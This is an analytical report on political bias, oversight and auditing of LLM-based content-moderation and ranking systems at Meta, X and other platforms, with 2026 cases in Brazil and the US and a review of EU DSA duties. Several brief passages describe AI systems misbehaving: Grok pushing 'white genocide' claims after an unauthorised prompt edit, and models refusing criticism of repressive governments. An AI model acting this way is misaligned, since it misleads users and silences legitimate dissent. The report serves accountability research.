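People who object to ranking by social values often treat engagement as the neutral alternative, and their case has some merit. A platform that ranks by engagement applies one formula to everybody and doesn't have to decide which opinions are constructive. The results follow from what users do rather than from how staff or a language model rate a post. People who spend time on angry political arguments may want to read them, and a platform that moves those arguments down is overruling their choice. The worse experiences that participants reported to Stray and colleagues lend some support to this complaint.

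But the formula also contains choices about what to value. X's engineers made a predicted reply between people who follow each other count for 40 times as much as a predicted like did in August, which favours conversation over likes. They have also built, but not switched on, a 70 percent cut for strangers' posts that attract unusually many reposts or link clicks. According to Mick, X calls the measure "negativity", although it is based on behaviour rather than the post's content.

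Ranking by engagement can also have unintended political effects. Nature Asia (2026) summarises an experiment by Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues, who found that X's algorithm promoted conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets. This doesn't establish that X meant to favour conservatives, since their posts may have attracted more engagement, but applying the same formula to everyone can still change the political balance of a feed. Stray and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which toxic posts and posts hostile to the other side received more engagement, so a ranking that rewards engagement will tend to reward hostility.

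In an earlier set of experiments, researchers working with Meta restored chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or demoted sources that shared a user's politics. None of these changes affected polarisation. The results are reasonable evidence that these particular changes do little over the periods studied. They don't establish that the political harm of engagement ranking is exaggerated, because none of the experiments scored posts for hostility and moved the worst ones down.

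Ranking for social values has a political drawback that its supporters can overlook. The alternative that downranked toxicity also penalised moral outrage, so a post condemning a police killing would probably fall further than a calm defence of the officers, even if both followed the rules. Diverse Approval favours posts that supporters of both parties would like, which puts unpopular causes at a disadvantage, including some that most people may later come to support. Stray and colleagues recognise that disagreement is a normal part of democracy and say that their target is hostility. But a classifier has to tell the two apart in each post, and models still make mistakes with irony, quotation and direct argument.

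When a platform states the value it ranks by, people can dispute it and researchers can test whether the ranking achieves it. Critics can argue, for instance, that moral outrage doesn't belong in a toxicity score, and the platform can remove it from the score and measure what changes. A preference for hostile posts that results from ranking by engagement is harder to dispute because no engineer wrote it down. Engagement is therefore a poor standard of neutrality, but that doesn't make every alternative fair.

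A platform could test toxicity scores and engagement predictions for political bias in the same way. It would take permitted posts from the left and right that experts consider equally hostile, rank them with and without each term in the formula, and record how far they move. If adding a toxicity score lowered one side's posts by 10 places on average and the other's by 40, the ranking would be treating the two sides unequally, even if the score also reduced polarisation. The same gap would be just as unfair if it came from the weight on predicted replies.

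## What a platform's control of the classifier puts at risk

The company that runs an LLM classifier usually writes the policy, picks the model, sets the thresholds and ranking weights, and keeps the only full record of the decisions. Newspaper owners have similar control over what they print, but anyone can read the whole paper. A platform's users see only their own feeds and their own penalties, so they can't easily tell whether the system treats other people differently.

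### Changing a rule by editing a prompt

With an LLM classifier, one engineer can change a moderation rule by adding a sentence such as "treat mockery of public officials as harassment" to the prompt, without changing the published policy. Changing a rule used to involve many people, because a company had to retrain its classifier on new labels or send new instructions to thousands of contractors, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist.

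Something similar happened in May 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot, although it affected answers rather than moderation. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation. Users noticed quickly because the replies were public and bizarre. They would be less likely to notice a small shift in a classifier's labels, which would be neither public nor bizarre.

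Suppose political posts make up 5 percent of a platform's posts, and an edit to the classifier wrongly removes 1 percent of them. Wrongful removals would rise by 0.05 percent of all posts. Meta reports wrongful removals only as "less than 0.1 percent" of all posts, so an increase of that size could go unreported.

A secret edit may also do less than its author intends. Zhang and colleagues found that models often apply a built-in notion of harm regardless of the criterion they are given. An edit also normally leaves a trace in the company's records, while a spoken instruction to a review team may not. This trace helps only if someone with no stake in the edit can see it.

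### Preferences built into the model

A developer can also train a preference into a model by rewarding some answers over others. The preference then affects every decision without appearing in the policy or the prompt. With Meta's switch from Gemini to its own Muse Spark, the same company trains the model, writes the rules and enforces them.

Governments can influence developers through laws, threats and purchasing. A July 2025 executive order, for example, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. The best evidence that models reflect the wishes of states comes from the Oversight Board's test, where models refused more requests to criticise governments that punish criticism. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the refusal rate reached 45 percent for China, and that the models were also more likely to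 advise against protesting when a government restricts speech. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". A classifier with the same tendency might flag an Australian's criticism of the Chinese government, though the Board tested only refusals.

There is little evidence that owners have steered labels towards their own politics. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said he would work with Donald Trump against governments that regulate social media. Yet Meta's Llama models were among those that judged the right more harshly in the studies described earlier. Those models date from 2024, so the findings can't rule out steering in Muse Spark. But they show that a model's lean can differ from its owner's, and that a lean in the labels doesn't prove that anyone intended it.

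### One supplier's errors on many platforms

Suppose three platforms use different classifiers, each of which wrongly flags 5 percent of permitted posts, and their mistakes are unrelated. All three would flag about one permitted post in 8,000. If they used the same model with the same policy and threshold, all three would flag one in 20, and a user wrongly penalised on one platform could not avoid the error by moving to another.

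Some of the conditions that could lead platforms to make the same mistakes exist. Bluesky relies on Hive for most of its main labels, and OpenAI gives away a moderation model and ready-made policies. TikTok's researchers found that even different models can share mistakes.

But Fasching and Lelkes found that different suppliers' systems score the same sentences very differently. A shared supplier can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, and small platforms could rarely build a system as good themselves. For now, the risk is clearest within a single company such as Meta, whose shared systems can affect Facebook, Instagram and Threads together.

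### Lula's complaint in Brazil

In autumn 2026, a president, a protest movement and a Senate candidate each objected to restrictions on Meta's platforms, and each time Meta blamed errors in its systems.

On 10 October, the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained to the Superior Electoral Court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Senator Flávio Bolsonaro, through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. The two faced each other in a runoff on 25 October, after Bolsonaro won the first round by 47 percent to 45. On the day of the complaint, Justice Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to respond and asked whether it had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded them from recommendations or blocked them in some places. *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (Richter, 2026) reports that Bellizze noted the alleged events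 took place in an environment only Meta controlled.

Lula's party pointed out that Bolsonaro's page had 2.96 times as much engagement as Lula's, despite having 17.2 percent fewer followers. This is weak evidence of suppression, since Bolsonaro's followers may have been more enthusiastic. Meta called the allegations "simply false" and said that many of the technical faults had also affected other countries and accounts. The campaign replied that Meta had given no evidence of this (Pordeus León, 2026, *Meta alega problemas técnicos para menor alcance de Lula nas redes*).

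On 15 October the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. The next day Meta blamed global glitches, anti-fraud measures and compliance with regulations. *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil* (Savarese, 2026) reports that one glitch had frozen view counts on Instagram videos in more than 100 countries. *Meta niega interferir en los comicios de Brasil* (EFE, 2026) reports that Meta admitted an error had harmed Lula. Also on 16 October, the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* published internal messages in which Meta's staff acknowledged that restrictions had hurt the paid promotion of Lula's posts and that Instagram's search had improperly suggested Bolsonaro's profile, according to *Meta reconhece, em mensagens internas, prejuízo a Lula* (Brasil de Fato, 2026).

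The court found Meta's first answer insufficient. On 19 October it gave the company 24 hours to show that its algorithms and AI treated the candidates equally. The daily fine would otherwise double, according to MercoPress' *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court it treats* (2026). Meta listed 17 measures in reply. Savarese's *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026) reports that one was to have a person review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours.

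Electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta still hadn't fully complied, partly because it hadn't explained how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. Bolsonaro's campaign joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won with 51.8 percent of the valid votes. Wallace reports that by 3 November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta, and that federal prosecutors had filed a separate suit over account takedowns.

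The complaint and later disclosures covered several systems. Some of the details come from leaked company records described by Dias (2026), in *Novos documentos internos da Meta registram falhas no perfil de Lula*:

| Problem | System involved | Cause, if known |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for "Lula" did not bring up Lula's profile | Instagram search | A rule that required a match of at least five characters |
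| Restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts | Fraud enforcement | Excessive enforcement, according to the Oversight Board |
| "Flávio, future prisoner" became "Flávio, future president" | Automatic translation | Unknown, though the Portuguese words look alike |
| Lula's videos shrank to six seconds when people shared them | Instagram Stories | Unexplained in the records |
| Some comments on Lula's posts did not appear | Comment ordering and filters | Partly unexplained; an account's own managers can also set filters |

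Only the fraud enforcement did a similar job to the classifiers in earlier sections, and the Board did not say whether that enforcement used a language model.

A real technical error can have a one-sided effect, as the search rule did. The rule applied equally to every name, but "Lula" has four letters and "Flávio" has six. Meta had identified the problem by 10 October, yet the search still failed when Dias and a colleague tested it later in the month. Meta told another outlet that its search does not recommend candidates' accounts, to comply with election rules, and that it favours nobody.

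An internal report of 19 October listed at least six high-priority problems with Lula's account that were still open. The list covered only his account, so it doesn't show how many problems the other candidate had. Dias reports that several faults affected only Lula, but a fair comparison would need Meta's records for both accounts over the same weeks.

### The No Kings account

On 17 October, the No Kings coalition held a national day of protest against the Trump administration and encouraged people to vote early. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for about 90 minutes. The organisers did not regain full access until 5:33 p.m.

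Meta first attributed the suspension to an unusually high rate of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said that a tool using Anthropic's AI model Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags through the account in intense bursts, at about four times the normal rate. Its security system had misclassified this as bot traffic. A second automated review detected the mistake about an hour later, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026).

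If Meta's explanation is right, the failure was in its network security system, which reacted to how the account read Instagram rather than to what it posted. The coalition said the explanation did not "add up" and that it had received reports of restrictions on other posts about the protests. Meta may have changed its explanation because engineers found the real cause overnight, or its first answer may have been a guess.

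The Oversight Board (2026) said Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. It also questioned why No Kings was not in cross-check, a programme that requires human review before Meta penalises certain important accounts.

### The Florida Senate candidate's page

Ten days later, Meta suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an Instagram page belonging to Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for a US Senate seat in Florida. Her campaign was posting from a rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community, a week before the election. Instagram said that the account or activity on it had broken its "account integrity" rules. Nixon had until 25 April 2027 to appeal, but a successful appeal after the election on 3 November would have been too late to help her campaign.

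*Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the campaign page was back by early the next morning. Meta later blamed an error in this case too. The notice concerned the whole account, so there is no sign that an LLM classifier misread a post.

### What outsiders can't test

The 50501 Movement, which helps organise the protests, did not think the two American suspensions were mistakes. A more ordinary explanation for the timing is that political accounts are busiest during rallies and protests, so a security system that reacts to sudden activity is most likely to suspend them by mistake then. News reports also reveal little about how many conservative or non-political accounts Meta suspended in the same weeks. None of the three disputes by itself shows intent.

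Outsiders can sometimes check a platform's claim of "technical error". People in other countries could see whether their view counts had frozen, and anyone could type "Lula" into Instagram. But only Meta can check whether its security system suspends left-wing and right-wing accounts equally often when their traffic looks the same. Users receive the same notice whether a restriction was deliberate or accidental. Even a real error can involve a choice, since the company decides how quickly to fix it and which accounts get extra protection.

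### The platforms' case for control

Central control has benefits. If a platform gives one model the same policy for every post, moderation decisions depend less on which of thousands of reviewers sees a post. The company can also rerun the model on a million posts with the party names swapped, which no one could do with human reviewers. A single operator can correct a dangerous mistake everywhere within minutes, and users know who is responsible for it.

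No human workforce could read everything that people post. Meta says its new systems can work in 98 percent of the languages spoken online. Aswad and colleagues agree that, if the plans succeed, the systems could improve moderation in languages that have had little of it, reduce wrongful removals and give users better explanations. The systems could also spare reviewers some of the worst material, which can seriously harm them. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle claims by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health.

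Platforms have a strong claim to set their own rules. A forum for Catholics or for cancer patients would be much less useful to its members if it had to carry every lawful post, and a larger network can reasonably ban slurs. Users who dislike the rules can leave, although a candidate who needs to reach voters can't easily leave Instagram a week before an election.

These arguments are strongest when the model applies the rule the platform published. A consistent classifier repeats its mistakes, including any it makes in languages other than English.

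### US law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government, not private companies, so it gave neither No Kings nor Nixon a claim against Meta. It also protects the companies. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws limiting large platforms' power to remove or downrank posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered the laws' full reach. But the majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it filters and orders its main feed by its own standards, and that a state can't override those choices to produce a balance of opinion it prefers.

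The majority left open whether this protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A toxicity penalty might therefore be easier to defend in court than a feed based purely on engagement.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion how far the protection extends to AI. She reasoned that if people decide to remove posts that take a certain position and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their choice. She then asked whether a human being has made an expressive choice at all if the owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and the tool uses a large language model to determine what counts as hateful.

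A platform could answer that it chose the model, tested it and kept it because it liked the results, much as a publisher hires an editor. The comparison is imperfect because an editor is a person with free-speech rights, and because the platform may not know what the model treats as hateful. Under Barrett's reasoning, a platform that gives the model a detailed policy has a stronger free-speech claim than one that only asks "Is this hateful?", because people have made more of the decisions. That claim would weaken if tests showed that the model ignored the policy.

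Later rulings have not settled the question. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court relied on *Moody* to treat TikTok's recommendations as the company's own speech. It concluded that the law protecting platforms from suits over users' posts did not cover those recommendations, so a platform that claims its feed as expression may become liable for it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida cited Barrett's opinion and declined, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025), another appeals court reasoned that whether a feed's algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about each platform. None of these cases concerned an LLM that enforces a content policy.

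### Government control as a remedy

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, has proposed treating some political bias as deception. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. The proposal concerns answers rather than moderation labels, but similar reasoning could apply to a platform that promised even-handed enforcement and secretly instructed its classifier to be stricter with one political party.

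A ban on breaking such promises would be fairly easy to defend, because a court could compare the promise with the prompt. It would be harder to defend letting officials decide what an undistorted answer is. Calvert, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls the proposal's standard of consumers' "reasonable expectations" amorphous and notes that all but one of its examples are hypothetical. An agency could use such a loose standard against companies whose models criticise the president. If developers trained their models to avoid trouble with the agency, government pressure would have created the kind of hidden preference that the FTC says it wants to prevent.

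The Brazilian case better supports intervention. Within ten days of the complaint, the court had obtained a list of measures and a promise of fast human review, which the campaign could not have obtained by itself. Courts also hear both sides. Savarese mentions a 2019 precedent in which a German court made Facebook restore a blocked political page.

"Equal treatment" can mean equal rules, equal error rates or equal reach, and these conflict when one candidate's followers are more active. Meta also had only 24 hours to prove that there was no restriction, which is difficult even for a company that has done nothing wrong. A court under a government's influence could use the same power to demand favourable treatment for the incumbent.

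Governments can regulate a platform's procedures more safely than its decisions about content. They can order it to review campaign suspensions within two hours, preserve records or disclose government requests without having to decide which posts are hateful or true. Some of the duties the European Union imposes on large platforms are of this kind. An agency could still misuse these powers, for example by investigating only the platforms its officials dislike.

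### Dividing control

A platform can also give several parties some control over the classifier. Since 2024, Bluesky has let outside groups run their own labelling services. Users subscribe to the services they want and choose whether a label hides a post, adds a warning or has no effect. A hidden change by one service affects only its subscribers, and they can switch to another. Models such as gpt-oss-safeguard make it easier for these groups to apply their own policies.

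Few volunteer groups could afford the computing power to label every Bluesky post with a language model. Most users would probably keep the default, so whoever chose it would retain much of the power. People could also pick services that hide all disagreement. And a filter doesn't protect someone from harassment that other people can still see and spread, so the platform has to keep some rules for everyone.

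User-chosen classifiers would not have prevented the disputes of autumn 2026, because the platform would normally still control advertising, search and account security. Whatever hate-speech filter Lula's supporters had chosen, Instagram's search would still have failed to find his name.

Publishing prompts would help more against secret rule changes. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the incident in May 2025. Outsiders can compare versions, and if the model is also public, they can run test posts through both. But they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and the prompt doesn't show what the model learned in training.

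A public prompt and a downloadable model also help people who want to evade the rules. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of violations, and a spammer writes ten versions of a forbidden post. If each version had an independent 20 percent chance of getting through, there would be an 89 percent chance that at least one did. Spammers can already experiment by posting, but the platform can notice and ban them. With the prompt and the model, they could test versions in private.

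This objection is much stronger for fraud and security than for hate speech. Meta already publishes detailed enforcement instructions, so publishing the prompt for a hate-speech rule would probably reveal little more. A platform could publish the prompts for rules about opinions and let a trusted outsider inspect the prompts for rules about fraud and security. Without that inspection, the public would still know least about the kinds of systems that failed No Kings and Lula's advertisers.

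A change log would record when the company altered a prompt, model or threshold, who approved the change, and how many labels it changed on a fixed set of posts. It would not need to reveal the exact trigger for a security rule. In Brazil, a log could have shown whether the five-character search rule was introduced before or during the campaign. An important entry could be hard to find among thousands of trivial ones, so the platform should highlight changes that affect many labels or one political side more than the other.

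Finally, a platform can separate policy from engineering. Policy staff would write the rules, engineers would run the system, and neither could change a live prompt without the other's approval. Staff who deal with governments and advertisers could not edit it. The platform would need an exception for emergencies, such as a livestreamed shooting, with a review afterwards. This would make an unauthorised edit like the one to Grok harder. It would give much less protection against an owner, who employs both teams and could fire either for refusing a change.

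## Checking a platform's classifier from outside

A court in Brazil could order Meta to explain itself, but most people who suspect a classifier of bias have no court order and must rely on what they can observe or what the platform releases.

### Six kinds of access

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public posts | Which rule-breaking posts are still online | Which posts the platform removed or downranked |
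| Test accounts | Whether changing one thing, such as a party name, changes the outcome | How often real users run into the difference |
| Data donated by users | What real people saw, and which penalties they received | Whether people who didn't volunteer had the same experience |
| Company reports | The company's totals and how they change over time | Whether the totals are right |
| Source code | Which signals the system uses and how it combines them | The settings in live use, and anything inside a separate model |
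| The model, its prompts and its stored outputs | Error rates on posts the auditor chooses, and the label each real post received | Whether the platform supplied the version it really uses |

Public posts are most useful for finding false negatives. If experts find 300 clear violations in a random sample of week-old posts, the platform has missed or tolerated them. False positives are harder to find because removed posts are missing from the sample. An auditor who collects posts as they appear and checks again later can see which have disappeared, but often can't tell whether the platform or the author deleted them.

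Test accounts, which researchers call sock puppets, give better evidence of cause because the auditor controls what differs between them. But detecting small differences takes many posts. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of one side's permitted posts and 10 percent of the other's. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that gap, the auditor would need to publish about 430 posts for each side. Publishing that many posts from a few new accounts could trigger the platform's spam defences, which would ruin the test.

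Donated data comes from real accounts, but people who think a platform has treated them badly may be more likely to volunteer. Outsiders can't check company reports, though these reports can include findings that reflect badly on the company. For example, Twitter's researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite that study and point out that evidence of what a system does rarely shows which part of it is responsible. Source code can help identify that part, but auditors have seldom had access to any. A review of 176 algorithm audits found only one, an audit of news apps, that had inspected source code.

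### An audit of X's 2025 code

X first published code for its recommendation system in 2023. A large update in September 2025 added labels from its language model, Grok. Bekavac and Mayer, of the University of St. Gallen, published an audit of this version in November 2026. It has about 615,000 lines, so instead of reading them all, they worked backwards from the finished timeline:

1. Use X's public statements to list the components that X describes as live or new.
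2. Start at the code that assembles the timeline and follow it to each of those components.
3. Set aside any code that the current timeline never calls.
4. Trace each remaining signal back to its source, or to the point where it leaves the released code.
5. Grade each component by how much of it an outsider can inspect, and record each missing piece as a "dead end".

They used four grades:

| Level | What X released | Example |
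|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | A filter that drops posts more than 48 hours old |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the settings in live use | A multiplier for posts by strangers, 0.75 by default |
| III. Interface only | The request to a separate service, and the type of answer it returns | Grok's labels |
| IV. Opaque | Only a name | A table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into feeds |

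X's released code shows how the system decides whether to show a paying user's reply to someone who doesn't follow them. A model called Navi predicts the chance of each of 15 reactions, such as a like, and the system adds up the weighted predictions. By default, it then multiplies the score by 0.75 because the reader doesn't follow the author, and by 0.75 again because the post is a reply, which leaves about 56 percent. But the release doesn't include Navi, and its weights are all set to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. If X has turned on the relevant filters, they remove the reply when Grok has labelled it gore, adult content, spam or violent. The release includes the code for these filters but doesn't define "spam".

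Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends, ten of them at levels III and IV, the two hardest to inspect. They conclude that the components that decide which posts X filters and how it ranks them are at these two levels. This is true of the ranking models and Grok's labels, but slightly too broad, because the age filter is at level I and the ranking weights are at level II.

The treatment of paying users shows how a visible rule can become a hidden one. By default, the 2023 code multiplied the scores of their posts by four when shown to followers and by two when shown to other users. Those multipliers are gone, but the ranking model still receives the author's paid verification status, and the code doesn't show how much that status affects ranking.

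The release still contains old code that refers to 36 settings, including some for filtering out posts from "competitor" accounts. The 2025 timeline never runs that code, so excluding it prevented some false findings.

The audit also found that Grok can label a post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label is only for tracking and doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step that used it. But the system can log how many posts of each kind it shows to each user. This logging is off by default, and the code doesn't show whether X has turned it on or how X might use the counts.

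A code audit can't establish what was running on X's servers, and Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the rewritten system that X released in January 2026.

### Why more code doesn't reproduce a decision

In conventional software, the code contains the rule. If a program hides posts containing any word on a list, an outsider with both can run a post through the program and get the same result as the platform. When a language model labels posts, the surrounding code only receives an answer such as "spam: yes". The rule depends on the prompt and billions of numbers inside the model, so releasing more of the surrounding code would not show how a post gets that label.

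The label's name is also weak evidence of what it covers. Bekavac and Mayer mention files from Meta's AI agent, Muse, that someone posted online. A "safety blocklist" in those files included the websites of the *New York Times*, the BBC and the Associated Press.

Publishing the prompt and the model would help, but rerunning them on the same post could still produce a different label. X's system labels each post once and stores the result. At the rate Yue measured for Claude Haiku 5.5, an auditor who reran 10,000 decisions would find about 240 mismatches even if the platform had been honest, and could not distinguish them from labels someone had altered.

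To check what happened to one post, an auditor needs the stored label, the prompt, the model version and the context the model received. Rerunning the classifier is still useful for measuring error rates across many posts, since random changes in its labels mostly cancel out.

A platform could make a language model's labels reproducible by fixing the model's random choices and computing set-up, though auditors would then need the same set-up. Bekavac and Mayer therefore overstate the problem when they call the labels unreproducible "by construction". Older classifiers were not fully open either. X published the training code for its 2023 abuse classifier but withheld the data and the trained model, so that classifier is also at level III in the audit.

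### Criticism of the January 2026 release

In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Hamburg media research institute, argues that the rewritten code is less transparent than it first appears. Wiedemann says earlier versions openly showed preferences for Elon Musk's posts, whereas preferences are now inside a trained model. That model learns to favour posts that attract many reactions, and populist and right-wing accounts attract a disproportionate share through insults and outrage. Musk would therefore not need to tell engineers to favour their posts.

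As Wiedemann points out, the code can't show what a model has learned, so it also can't confirm that this model favours the right. Gauthier and colleagues found in an experiment that X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, which is consistent with Wiedemann's argument but doesn't establish the cause. The institute also criticised the absence of ranking weights and training data, and X has since published the weights.

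### What the Digital Services Act provides

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Its strictest duties apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok.

| Duty | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on automated moderation (Article 15) | The platform's figures for accuracy and possible error rates, which the largest platforms must give for each official EU language | No breakdown by group or political side |
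| Reasons for decisions (Article 17) | The rule the platform applied, and whether software found the post or made the decision | The model, prompt and score |
| Appeals (Article 20) | A decision that software can't make alone | How carefully a person looks at the case |
| Ranking parameters (Article 27) | The main ranking criteria in plain language | The numerical weights |
| Risk assessment and mitigation (Articles 34 and 35) | The platform's account of risks to elections, free expression and other rights, and of its response | The platform assesses itself |
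| Independent audits (Article 37) | A yearly outside check on whether the platform meets its duties | The platform pays the auditor and can remove confidential details before publication |
| Data access (Article 40) | Non-public data for approved researchers, and explanations of algorithms for regulators | The platform can object on grounds such as trade secrets |

Article 17 covers downranking as well as removal, but only if the platform restricts a post for being illegal or breaking its rules. If a post follows the rules but ranks lower because of its toxicity score, the platform probably doesn't have to tell the author. Article 20 adds little protection if reviewers defer to the model.

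For Article 35, the Oversight Board's *Reasonable, proportionate and effective* (2025) proposes judging platforms' measures by a test from human-rights law. Under this test, a restriction must rest on a clear rule, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. A classifier whose prompt is only "Is this hateful?" would have difficulty meeting the requirement for a clear rule. Audits under Article 37 could cover these requirements, but Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that without concrete methods, audits may give a platform credibility it hasn't earned.

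Article 40 is the most useful duty for testing a classifier. It doesn't mention source code, but it doesn't rule out requesting it. Bekavac and Mayer suggest requesting what they couldn't find out themselves, for example the political label's prompt, label definitions, accuracy figures and a sample of stored labels. To test for bias, researchers should also request a random sample of posts that includes unflagged ones, then have experts label it. But the access is for studying risks in the EU, so Lula's campaign could not have used it to investigate a Brazilian election.

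### Whether published error rates are comparable

Article 15 requires accuracy figures but does not define accuracy. Wei and colleagues, who developed the sampling method described earlier, argue that it should mean precision and recall. Meta calls its figure of less than 0.1 percent "enforcement precision," although it is a share of all posts, not of removals.

Suppose a platform hosts 10 million posts and removes 20,000, of which 4,000 broke no rule. Users appeal 1,000 removals, and 400 appeals succeed. The platform could report any of these as its error rate:

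| Calculation | "Error rate" |
|---|---|
| Wrongful removals / all posts | 0.04% |
| Successful appeals / all removals | 2% |
| Wrongful removals / all removals | 20% |
| Successful appeals / all appeals | 40% |

Two equally accurate platforms could therefore publish very different figures. Even if both used the same formula, a platform that mostly removes obvious spam would look more accurate than one that mostly judges hate speech. The EU has introduced a common template for these reports, but a shared layout doesn't make the posts or the reference labels comparable. For a fair comparison, independent experts would have to label a set of posts under each platform's policy, and each classifier would have to judge those same posts.

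### Enforcement so far

In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, which it enforces against the largest platforms. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes the Commission's objections to X's paid checkmark and advertising archive. The third breach concerned researchers' access to data. None of the three concerned how X ranks posts.

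In July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to correct the problems, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). The fine remains in dispute, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government would join the effort to overturn it.

In January 2026, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service, and extended an existing investigation into X's recommender systems (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

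Meta avoided a possible fine by promising to make it easier to report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* announced on 30 November 2026 that these promises were legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. When they appeal a removal or demotion, they will be able to explain their argument in a text box and attach three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026).

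These changes will make errors easier to contest, but won't necessarily make them less common. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) calls the improvements superficial and notes that unjustified account suspensions remain a problem.

Three days later, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to assess and reduce the risk of scam advertisements. If it confirms this, it could fine Meta up to 6 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Because the case concerns harmful material that Meta left up, it could push the company towards stricter automated enforcement. A regulator that penalises missed violations therefore also needs to check for wrongful removals.

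On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's For You feed can draw vulnerable people into endless videos about sadness or body image. The finding covers both how TikTok assessed this risk and what it did about it, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. In early 2026, the Commission was still investigating researchers' access to TikTok's data, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*.

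So far, none of these findings has established whether a platform's classifier makes more mistakes about one political side, group or language than another.

### The Oversight Board and Meta's tests

In March 2026, Aswad and colleagues urged Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) so that the public could see how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. They also called for regular audits of actual performance. The two averages Meta gave the *Guardian* in November are far less than they asked for.

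On 1 October the Oversight Board announced an inquiry into moderation by language models. It asked for evidence on how these models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass posts to people, how they perform in languages with little training text, and how to audit them. According to the Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the inquiry will draw on early, confidential access to Meta's system and lead to guidance for the whole industry.

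This access could reveal problems that outsiders would miss, but readers will have to trust the Board's account unless Meta lets it publish the underlying results. Meta also funds the Board and can decline its recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had answered 326 recommendations and had committed to implementing 80 percent of them or exploring whether it could.

Outside groups can supply knowledge that a general test set lacks. CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, told the inquiry about an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing outside Auschwitz. Its caption used a juice-box emoji as code for "Jews", which sounds like "juice". A test set built without people who know such codes could not show whether a classifier misses them. CyberWell also raised concerns about inconsistent enforcement against accounts with many followers. A platform could check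 for this by comparing error rates across accounts with different audience sizes.

### A minimum disclosure list

For each classifier that removes or downranks posts, a platform should disclose six things, including the prompts, thresholds and stored outputs. For fraud and security rules, it could give the prompts and thresholds to a trusted inspector instead of the public. Stored outputs contain users' posts, so only approved researchers should have access to them.

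- **The policy text,** including exceptions and internal instructions. Without it, outsiders can't distinguish a classifier's mistake from the correct application of a rule they dislike.
- **The prompt,** including any examples. Outsiders can compare it with the published policy to see whether the platform has given the model a different rule.
- **The exact model version.** Models can apply the same rule with very different strictness, as Zhang and colleagues found. A product name is not enough if the company updates the model without renaming it.
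- **The threshold for each action,** or the score's weight if the platform uses it for ranking. This shows how the platform weighs wrongful penalties against missed violations.
- **Results on expert-labelled posts, by group and language.** These reveal uneven errors that an average would hide. The platform should publish the underlying counts and explain how it chose the posts and who labelled them. For political content, it should separate the results by political side.
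- **A change log.** Test results may not apply after the platform edits the prompt or replaces the model, and a dated log lets a user or a court find out which version judged a particular post.
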